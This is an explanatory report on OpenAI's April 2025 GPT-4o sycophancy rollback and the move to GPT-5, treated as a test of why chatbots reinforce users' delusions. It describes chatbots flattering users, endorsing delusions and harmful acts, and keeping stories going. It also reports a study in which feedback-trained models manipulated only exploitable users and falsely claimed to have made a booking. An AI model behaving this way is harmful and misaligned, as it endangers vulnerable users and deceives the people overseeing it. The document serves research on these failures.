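# The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the move to GPT-5 as a test of why chatbots reinforce delusions

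## What is being tested, and why a change of model can test it

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has run on a succession of language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI introduced one of these models, GPT-4o, in May 2024. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

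Over the same months, journalists and psychiatrists described people who had come to hold outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual explanation is sycophancy. On this account, the sycophancy account, chatbots agree even with delusions because companies trained them on human approval and people approve of agreement. Rival explanations include the role-play completion account, in which the chatbot merely continues a story the conversation has set up, and the goal-directed influence account, in which it steers the user towards some end of its own. The changes of model offer a way to check, because we can see whether ChatGPT reinforced fewer delusions, and whether fewer people came to harm, after OpenAI changed how it rewarded the chatbot's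 answers.

### How approval gets into a chat model

A language model at first learns only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through a second round of training, called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people and existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

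The score is a reward signal. OpenAI says it combines several of these, based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A developer can therefore make a model more flattering without instructing it to flatter, by giving users' approval more weight relative to the other signals. OpenAI believes something like this happened in April, when it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

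The step from approval to agreement has a mathematical form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Human raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer fits a scoring function to those choices, so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more probable it is that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. If raters lean towards answers that affirm the user's view, the scores will lean the same way. Training then reweights the model's answers:

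new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes towards reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user states a false belief and the model, before this training, would agree in 30 answers out of 100. If agreement earns one point more than correction, the share of agreeing answers rises to 54 in 100 when β is 1 and to 76 when β is 2. If correction earns the extra point instead, with β at 1, the share falls to 14. A model that starts out agreeing only once in 100 answers rises to about 3 when agreement earns the extra point and β is 1. Training of this sort amplifies a leaning that the model already has, and does little where the model is nearly certain of its answer.

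The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates. Still, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments, and that these rewards shifted behaviour in every configuration tried. The formula also explains why changing the reward is a useful test. If a tilt in the reward produces the agreement, removing or reversing the tilt should reduce it.

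People mostly approve of agreement, though not without limit. Participants in two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a sycophantic model's answers higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

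In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective version of a chatbot lower on respect and satisfaction than two sycophantic versions. But the unmodified chatbot, which was itself fairly sycophantic, had the highest average satisfaction, 4.41 against 3.76 for the objective version. This fits the reading that people mark down a chatbot that withholds agreement, but that extra flattery does little to raise their ratings. If so, a developer who followed approval scores would move towards a moderately agreeable chatbot, and it would take some further pressure to produce the April update.

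### Delusions, spirals and "AI psychosis"

The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) adopts this wording. A delusion may be persecutory (others are plotting against me), grandiose (I have a unique gift or mission) or erotomanic (someone is secretly in love with me). Because delusions are fixed by definition, someone who would drop a false belief when shown the evidence is only mistaken. This makes delusions hard to recognise in a chat log, because if the chatbot never offers conflicting evidence, a reader can't tell whether the user would have changed their mind.

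A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it treats the belief as true or adds to it. If a man is convinced that his neighbour sends him messages through the car radio, an answer that praises him for noticing treats the belief as true. An answer that explains what last night's songs meant adds to it, though "agreement" may not be the right word for that. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, observed both kinds of failure when they gave several models the same delusional conversation to continue. They also cite a distinction between agreement sycophancy, which is open praise and affirmation, and perspective sycophancy, in which the chatbot quietly mirrors the user's view of the world. A model can show one without the other, so a developer could remove the gushing tone that users complained about in April and leave the mirroring in place.

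A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief turn by turn. Chandra and colleagues model this mathematically with an imaginary user who is unsure which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, the chatbot reports a piece of evidence, and she revises her belief by the rules of probability. An impartial chatbot picks its evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks or makes up whatever best supports what she has just said. That makes her more confident, so she is more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round, and the chatbot supports it again. The exchange is a spiral if her confidence in the false claim grows over the rounds, and a catastrophic spiral if that confidence passes a set threshold, which in their simulations was 99% within 100 rounds.

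In real conversations, a chatbot does more than choose which evidence to present. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that sycophancy works together with two other features of chatbots: they imitate the user's own language, and they produce endless material fitted to the user's history and ideas. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Newspapers mostly call the phenomenon "AI psychosis", but the label is loose. Psychosis is a cluster of symptoms that can include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing what is not there), disordered thought and speech, and negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation or emotional expression. According to Nicholls and colleagues, most reported cases centre on delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically lack the other symptoms. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models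 (LLMs)*, a literature review, notes that "AI psychosis" is also not a formal diagnosis. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names the symptom without implying a diagnosis.

The choice of term affects who is counted. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI said it began its work on severe mental illness with psychosis and mania, and it classed isolated delusions among the less severe signals. A figure for "psychosis or mania" may therefore miss some of the people in the newspaper stories and include others whose illness has nothing to do with a chatbot.

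### The changes of model

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began replacing it with an earlier version of GPT-4o on 28 April. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*), restoring GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 3 October, OpenAI deployed a new version of GPT-5 that it had trained to respond better to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). Its published comparisons are between this version, "October GPT-5", and the 15 August version, "August GPT-5". OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. At that time, according to OpenAI (2026), 0.1% of users still chose it on a given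 day.

### A natural experiment

OpenAI changed ChatGPT for its own reasons, and no researcher assigned people to a more or less sycophantic version. Epidemiologists call this a natural experiment, and outsiders can study what followed. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different degrees of exposure. Its example is the minimum price that the Scottish government set for alcohol in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland before and after the policy with trends in England, which had no such policy. Without that comparison, a fall in Scottish deaths might be due to something else that happened in those years.

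The best natural experiments assign people to groups almost at random. In *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (2021), De Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues give the example of the London cholera outbreak studied by the physician John Snow. Two companies supplied water to houses more or less by chance, and only one had moved its intake upstream. Fewer people died in the houses with the cleaner water, and little else could explain the difference.

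ChatGPT's changes of model fall well short of that. In April, every user received and then lost the update within a few days of every other user, so there is no unexposed group of ChatGPT users for comparison. The nearest substitute would be people who used another company's chatbot over the same weeks. After August there were two groups, but users chose their own, and those who went back to GPT-4o were the ones who missed it enough to pay for it. In *Natural Experiments*, Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017) single out this kind of selective exposure as a key challenge for the method. Someone already deep in a delusional spiral with GPT-4o had more reason than most to return to it, so a higher rate of harm among its remaining users would not show that the model caused the harm.

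The difficulty with October is different, because OpenAI changed several things together. In September it had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would introduce parental controls and route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By late October it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break. If fewer people came to harm that winter, any of these changes might have helped.

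### Training, behaviour, harm

The sycophancy account makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the reward used in training changed, this changed the model's behaviour, and the change in behaviour changed the harm.

Only OpenAI can observe the training directly. In its account of the April update, it named the kinds of reward signal it uses but not how much weight each one gets. The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and the rollback restored an earlier version that was still sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

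Behaviour is easier to examine because researchers can run an experiment in which they give two models the same delusional message and compare the answers. The usual measure is the undesired-response rate, the share of answers that break a standard set by the developer or the researcher. To grade thousands of answers, researchers often use a model judge, a second language model that marks each answer against a written rubric. Most researchers reach the models through the API, a connection for programmers, which still offered GPT-4o after its removal from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Ordinary users use the chat interface (the website or app), which can differ from the API. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o of May 2024, not the April 2025 update. Test conversations are also deliberately harder than average. OpenAI selects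 its own because they are likely to draw a bad answer, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

A new model may give better answers on a test without reducing the number of people who come to harm. Users may stay on the older model, or the improvement may fade in a conversation hundreds of turns long. Companies often publish figures on prevalence, which is the share of users or messages that show signs of a condition, regardless of how the chatbot answers. Prevalence could stay level even if the answers improved a great deal, because many people who write to ChatGPT in a manic state would have been manic anyway. It could also fall because distressed users had left for another chatbot.

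The April update was live for less than a week, while the delusional spirals that journalists have described took weeks or months, so a drop in harm after the rollback would be hard to detect even if the sycophancy account were entirely correct. Although some users went back to GPT-4o after it was replaced in August, that change is a better test because it lasted longer and reached more people. Even so, delusions are not rare in the general population, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million users by early 2026, so some of them would have become deluded in any given month without a chatbot's help. Nicholls and colleagues think it is not yet possible to separate the cases that a chatbot caused from those it made worse or merely accompanied.

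## Theory: what each explanation predicts

A test of the sycophancy account is informative only where rival accounts predict something different. One well-documented case shows where the predictions differ. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days and came to believe that he had discovered mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished by the news site DT Next, reports that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him each time. The conversation began on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI started withdrawing the April update.

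### Agreement that accumulates

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, reviewed Brooks's transcript for the newspaper. She identified the point where ChatGPT's tone changed from straightforward to flattering, after Brooks made a sceptical remark about physics and ChatGPT called it "incredibly insightful". She attributed such flattery to users' liking for praise.

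A single compliment would be unlikely to persuade anyone that he could break the internet, so the sycophancy account in its strongest form relies on the effects of repeated agreement adding up. Suppose a user gives a belief a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and treats each agreeing reply as doubling the odds and each disagreeing reply as halving them. Five agreeing replies raise the odds to 32 to 9, or 78%. If one of the five disagrees instead, the odds end at 8 to 9, or 47%.

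The single disagreement keeps her below even odds for now. If the chatbot goes on agreeing 80% of the time, she will pass 99% confidence after about 17 replies on average, compared with 10 if it always agrees. If it agrees 60% of the time, she needs about 50. Her confidence stops rising only when agreement falls to half. A developer who cut agreement from 80% to 60% would therefore make the spiral about three times as long without ending it, and 50 replies is still far fewer than the more than 5,000 messages Brooks and ChatGPT exchanged.

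The user in this example makes the obvious mistake of counting every reply as fresh evidence, although the chatbot would probably have agreed with her whether or not she was right. A more careful reasoner might seem safe.

### The Bayesian model, step by step

To find out, Chandra and colleagues modeled a user who has doubts about vaccines. In the model, vaccines are safe, and the user starts out 50% confident that they are. Each round has four steps.

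1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each favours the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot picks a reply. With probability π it is sycophantic, and chooses or invents the report that best supports her opinion. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
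4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

At first the user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. If she receives twelve more reports for the claim than against it, her confidence in it rises from 50% to above 99%, the threshold for a catastrophic spiral.

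Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), catastrophic spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of all conversations, because the chatbot's reports no longer depended on the truth. The researchers also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above zero, so in the model sycophancy does harm beyond that of falsehood alone.

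These settings also imply a tipping point. When π is 0.5 and a user is more than 60% confident in the false claim, the reports she receives will, on average, strengthen her belief. When π is 0.2, that happens only above 90%, and below that level the reports tend to weaken it. Reducing sycophancy therefore protects users who are still unsure much better than users who are already convinced. This matters for a change of model like the one in August, when some users were already deep in a delusional spiral.

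The first remedy tested was a chatbot that could only choose among true pieces of evidence. Spirals became less frequent, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. Such a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which evidence to report. With two true pieces to choose from, it can find at least one that favours the false claim 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such evidence 40% of the time.

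The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She then estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies while revising her belief about vaccines. The warning made spirals much rarer at every level of π, but their rate stayed significantly above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From π = 0.6 upwards, the rate declined because constant agreement is easy to spot. With both remedies together, the rate was lower than for an unwarned user but still above the baseline from π = 0.2. The warned user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that selected true facts than to one that made facts up, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias.

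A moderately sycophantic chatbot might be more dangerous to a wary user than a blatantly sycophantic one. That possibility complicates any simple reading of the April rollback, because the update it reversed was blatant enough for users to complain within days.

The simulations show that sycophancy could be enough to cause spirals, even in someone who reasons well. But they cannot show that sycophancy caused Brooks's spiral, in which ChatGPT also introduced new ideas, including the claim that a national security agency was probably watching him.

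### Continuing the story

Toner calls chatbots "improv machines". They fit each reply to the conversation so far, as an improvising actor adds to a scene. By the time Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, the conversation was about a world-changing discovery, and advice to get some sleep and call a friend would have fit it poorly.

This explains why a chatbot would dismiss a user's doubts, which the sycophancy account explains less easily. A chatbot that simply agreed with Brooks's latest opinion should have agreed when he expressed doubt. In one of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues describe, a user cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. Defenders of the sycophancy account can reply that these users wanted reassurance, and that training rewards chatbots for giving people what they want. That may be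 true, but it makes the account harder to test, because a transcript doesn't record what a user hoped to hear.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) explains the role-play account in literary terms. Improvising actors follow a rule called "yes, and", which means accepting what a partner offers and then building on it. A chatbot accepts what the user offers because it is sycophantic, and builds on it through next-word prediction, which draws on familiar plots such as the machine that falls in love or the inventor with a brilliant artificial assistant. Unlike actors, chatbots offer no resistance.

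Roine and colleagues' first example is a February 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Roose asked the chatbot questions that presupposed it had feelings, then suggested that its makers feared it would betray them, and it listed ways it might harm humanity. When he told it that he trusted and liked it, it declared its love for him. When he later asked for help buying a rake, it went back to writing like a search engine. Roine and colleagues also attribute this behaviour to training for engagement, so their analysis doesn't isolate role-play as a cause.

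A chatbot can also introduce a stock plot that the user didn't ask for. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) collected Reddit discussions about sycophancy and related complaints. One user asked for help with an email dismissing a colleague, and ChatGPT cast the colleague as a villain and closed with a motivational speech. The researchers attribute this to excessive validation, though the user had never suggested that the colleague was a villain.

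The most direct evidence for a mechanism comes from the models' internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 characters and recorded the patterns of internal activity for each. The patterns varied most along a line with the ordinary helpful assistant at one end and figures such as ghosts and bards at the other. In simulated conversations, requests for help with coding or writing kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and discussions of the AI's own nature moved them away from it. A reply's position on the line depended mostly on the user's latest message, which fits the episode with the rake.

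In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen 3 32B, one of the three models, was awakening, and the model called the user a pioneer. The researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping the model's internal activity within its usual range as an assistant. The model stopped reinforcing the delusion, without any change to its reward training. But this was a single conversation with a model much less capable than the leading commercial ones. Lu and colleagues also describe the original replies as sycophantic, so their intervention may have suppressed both flattery and storytelling.

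Under the role-play account, ChatGPT's memory may also matter, because a feature that carries over details from earlier chats lets a new conversation begin in the middle of the old story. According to DT Next, this feature dates to February 2025, and reports of delusional chats rose at about the same time. The feature was still on by default in August, so the April rollback had left it in place.

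### Steering towards an end

Some critics think that chatbots lead users somewhere. Their versions of the goal-directed influence account differ over whose goal it is.

The company's interest in keeping users could explain why chatbots reinforce delusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI threatens human survival, told the New York Times in an interview excerpted by Longreads (2025) that, to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user." Jared Moore, who studies chatbots at Stanford, speculated that the cliffhangers in Brooks's conversation might result from OpenAI optimising ChatGPT for engagement. Andrea Vallone, then safety research lead at OpenAI, said that the company instead optimises for retention, meaning that it wants people to return regularly but not stay for hours. But optimising for retention could also favour reinforcing delusions,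 since a man who thinks ChatGPT is helping him save the internet is likely to keep coming back.

The model itself could also have the goal. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues this on the grounds that ChatGPT can explain why it is harmful to tell someone on the edge of psychosis that he is a genius, yet does so anyway, and has continued despite its developers' efforts. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training produces strange drives that only loosely match what developers intended. They concede that chatbots show no mature strategy for causing psychosis. For instance, a chatbot that has captivated a hedge fund manager does not get him to pay other vulnerable people to talk to it. They expect companies to reduce the visible symptoms while the underlying drives remain.

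The gap is real, but we can explain it without assuming that the model has a drive. A model that continues the text it is given can produce sound advice about psychosis in one chat and a prophet's speech in another. Rewarding a model for winning approval could have the same result.

A third possibility is that the goal belongs to the character the model is playing. Adele Lopez, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), searched Reddit for people who posted on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be sentient. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a condensed version of her argument, holds that these characters express intentions that did not come from the user and act to keep themselves going. Lopez found that the vast majority of her cases started with GPT-4o, but that most large models could keep one going. If so, replacing GPT-4o should reduce new cases more than existing ones. But she searched specifically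 for such cases, and ChatGPT had far more users than its competitors, so the count alone cannot show that GPT-4o was unusually dangerous. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, observes that talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what the idea predicts.

### When training on approval teaches manipulation

Training on user feedback can produce both sycophancy and steering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained small open models, which already had ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, some users gave a thumbs-up when the model supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these wishes.

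The researchers then made only 2% of the users exploitable in this way. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In a separate booking task, the model learned to claim falsely that it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second model to filter out bad training examples, the first model stopped making that claim and began talking users out of booking.

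Language models played all the users in this study, and the exchanges were only one or two turns long, so it doesn't test spirals directly. But it raises the possibility that average sycophancy can fall without helping the people most at risk.

The GPT-4o update followed five months later, in April, and added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released it because trial users liked the model, although expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The result matched only part of what Williams and colleagues had found. Many users noticed the flattery because the update flattered users in general, whereas a model that manipulated one user in fifty would be much harder to catch.

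### Predictions for the changes of model

The table gives the change in delusion reinforcement that each account leads one to expect.

| Situation | Sycophancy | Role-play completion | Goal-directed influence | Can the result separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the April rollback | Returns to the level of the earlier GPT-4o, which is above zero | Little change where a story is already under way | Open flattery falls; older forms of steering remain | In principle, but the update was live too briefly to show up in records of harm |
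| After August GPT-5 | Falls wherever sycophancy falls | Falls more in fresh chats than in chats that continue a story | Flattery falls; subtler steering of susceptible users remains | **Same prediction** of an overall fall; different patterns within it |
| After October GPT-5 | Falls, because training now rewards correction | Falls, because the model learns to drop the story when a user seems unwell | Falls in conversations like those used in training; may persist elsewhere | **Same prediction** for the conversations OpenAI trained on |
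| In longer conversations | The user's belief grows even if the chatbot's rate of agreement stays constant | The rate of reinforcing replies rises as the story builds | Steering improves as the chatbot gathers details about the user | **Same prediction** of more harm; different rates per reply |
| In more capable models | No fixed direction; depends on the reward | No fixed direction; better at stories, but also at noticing that the user is serious | Steering becomes more effective and harder to detect | Weakly, since hidden steering looks like improvement |

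More harm in longer chats would fit every explanation, so it is more useful to measure whether each reply becomes more likely to reinforce the delusion as a chat goes on. Researchers can study this in real users' chat logs. For August GPT-5, comparing fresh chats with chats that continue an established story would be more informative than the overall comparison with GPT-4o in tests such as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

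When Brooks described his discovery to Google's Gemini in a new chat, Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to zero. When the newspaper's reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude part of the original conversation to continue, both endorsed his breakthroughs, as ChatGPT had. The difference favours the role-play account, but not decisively, because Brooks went to Gemini with doubts and a sycophantic chatbot might have agreed with those too.

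Evidence that the problem persists in newer models is also hard to interpret. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 677 test histories, and found that current chatbots still showed behaviors characteristic of these spirals. Either remaining sycophancy or an ability to continue stories could explain this result.

A better test would have the user express sincere doubt in the middle of an established story. A chatbot that follows the user's stated opinion should agree with the doubt, while one that follows the story should explain it away. A chatbot with a goal such as continued engagement should drop the belief when that keeps the user talking, and resist most when the user tries to leave.

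### Why a fall or a failure to fall would not settle the matter

A fall in harm after GPT-5 arrived could have several explanations. OpenAI cannot make a model less flattering without changing other things about it. A more sober model also plays a more sober character and gives the user less of a story to continue, so harm could fall even if role-play had been the whole cause. The same training might remove a learned habit of steering users. Publicity could also reduce harm if it led families to step in sooner.

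If harm did not fall, sycophancy might still have dropped, but not far enough. In the worked example, 60% agreement still leaves the user nearly certain. People already past the tipping point would keep spiralling even with a milder chatbot. Records of harm also lag, because a hospital admission or lawsuit may come months after the conversations that led to it. Totals can hide an improvement too. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and more than 900 million by early 2026, so a constant number of new cases would mean that the rate per user had fallen by more than a fifth.

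A graded pattern would support the sycophancy account much more strongly. The less a version of ChatGPT flatters users in ordinary conversation, the fewer delusions it would reinforce, including kinds that OpenAI had not trained it to handle. The strongest evidence against the account would be a model that readily contradicts users about everyday matters but still goes along with a delusion once the story is under way.

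## Company documents: the April 2025 update and its rollback

ChatGPT became much more sycophantic and then less so within a week in April 2025. Most of what outsiders know about that week comes from OpenAI's posts and from the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. For the investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

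### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to when GPT-4o saves memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more "proactive" way of guiding conversations. Neowin (2025) reported that the new version was available at release only in ChatGPT, not through the API.

Users soon shared screenshots of ChatGPT's praise. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT replied that this wasn't wrong, because the user had prioritized what mattered most to them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, includes another reply, in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick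 "genius".

Other answers were more worrying. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, and ChatGPT wrote them. Live Science (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was proud of someone for coming off their medication. VentureBeat (2025) mentions widespread reports that it supported delusions. OpenAI later said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. But users share the most striking answers, and some wrote absurd prompts to provoke them, so the screenshots don't show how often ChatGPT behaved this way.

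By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Willison compared leaked copies of the two versions and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap.

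OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. Most users therefore had the update for less than five days, and for the last day or two it ran with a prompt that discouraged flattery.

### What had changed in training

OpenAI gave two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

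Changes that look harmless individually can together make a model favour agreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores correction one point above agreement, and two separate changes each shift the balance by 0.6 points towards agreement. Correction still leads by 0.4 points after either change alone, but agreement leads by 0.2 after both. If a model agrees in 30 answers out of 100 before this training, then under the earlier reweighting formula with β at 5, it would agree in about 5 out of 100 after either change alone, but in 54 after both.

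OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It could have tested the explanation by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, but it published no such experiment. Its main example was the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it said had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and found that it gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Their report supports the sycophancy account's claim about training, although it rests on what staff concluded and not on published results.

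It is also unclear how new this use of feedback was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its post of 29 April, OpenAI described this feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The update may have added a separate reward signal for the feedback, or only given it more weight.

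Memory makes the cause harder to isolate. OpenAI had seen saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. The update changed when GPT-4o saved memories, and the rollback reversed the whole update at once, so the reward signal may not fully explain any drop in flattery that followed. Still, memory would have had little effect on an answer about a toaster and a trolley, so the reward signal is the more likely cause of that kind of praise.

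OpenAI didn't mention in either post what happened to memories saved during those days. If they survived, a user who was told on Saturday that his theory was brilliant may have returned on Wednesday to a less sycophantic model that still had memories of the theory. Under the role-play completion account, those memories could have been enough to restart the story.

### Why the review missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour, asked expert staff to try it, tested its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform with different groups of users.

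The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime, and were not designed to catch a chatbot harming a well-meaning user by agreeing with them. The results of the behavioural tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

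The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up clicks by flattering people would do well on the test because of that flattery.

OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose between versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates for the April update and tested a handful of them on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. User approval could therefore affect both how ChatGPT was trained and which trained model OpenAI released. Even if OpenAI removed the new reward signal from training, approval could still affect the choice of model.

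That second route existed before the April update. In its release notes for the August 2024 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed. If users prefer a little more agreement each time, repeatedly choosing the version they prefer could make a chatbot steadily more sycophantic without anyone intending it. This also gives some support to the version of the goal-directed influence account that blames the company's interest in keeping users, because OpenAI was selecting for return visits whether or not the model had any goal of its own.

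Some of the staff who tried the model sensed a problem, but OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI released HH, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

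Neither of OpenAI's posts contains a sycophancy score for HH or for the version before it, because OpenAI's release process did not include a sycophancy test. Outside researchers could not easily measure the difference either, since they run most of their tests through the API. The screenshots and OpenAI's description leave little doubt that HH was more sycophantic, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

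### Which version came back

OpenAI said only that it had returned users to "an earlier version" of GPT-4o, and other sources disagree about which one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was a version released in late March 2025, known internally as GG.

The evidence for March is stronger. In its release notes, OpenAI said it had reverted "the most recent update", and the GPT-4o update listed before that one is dated 27 March. Returning to November would also have undone an update from January. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose not to go back further than GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The confusion may have come from the API, where OpenAI had released the March version without a dated name.

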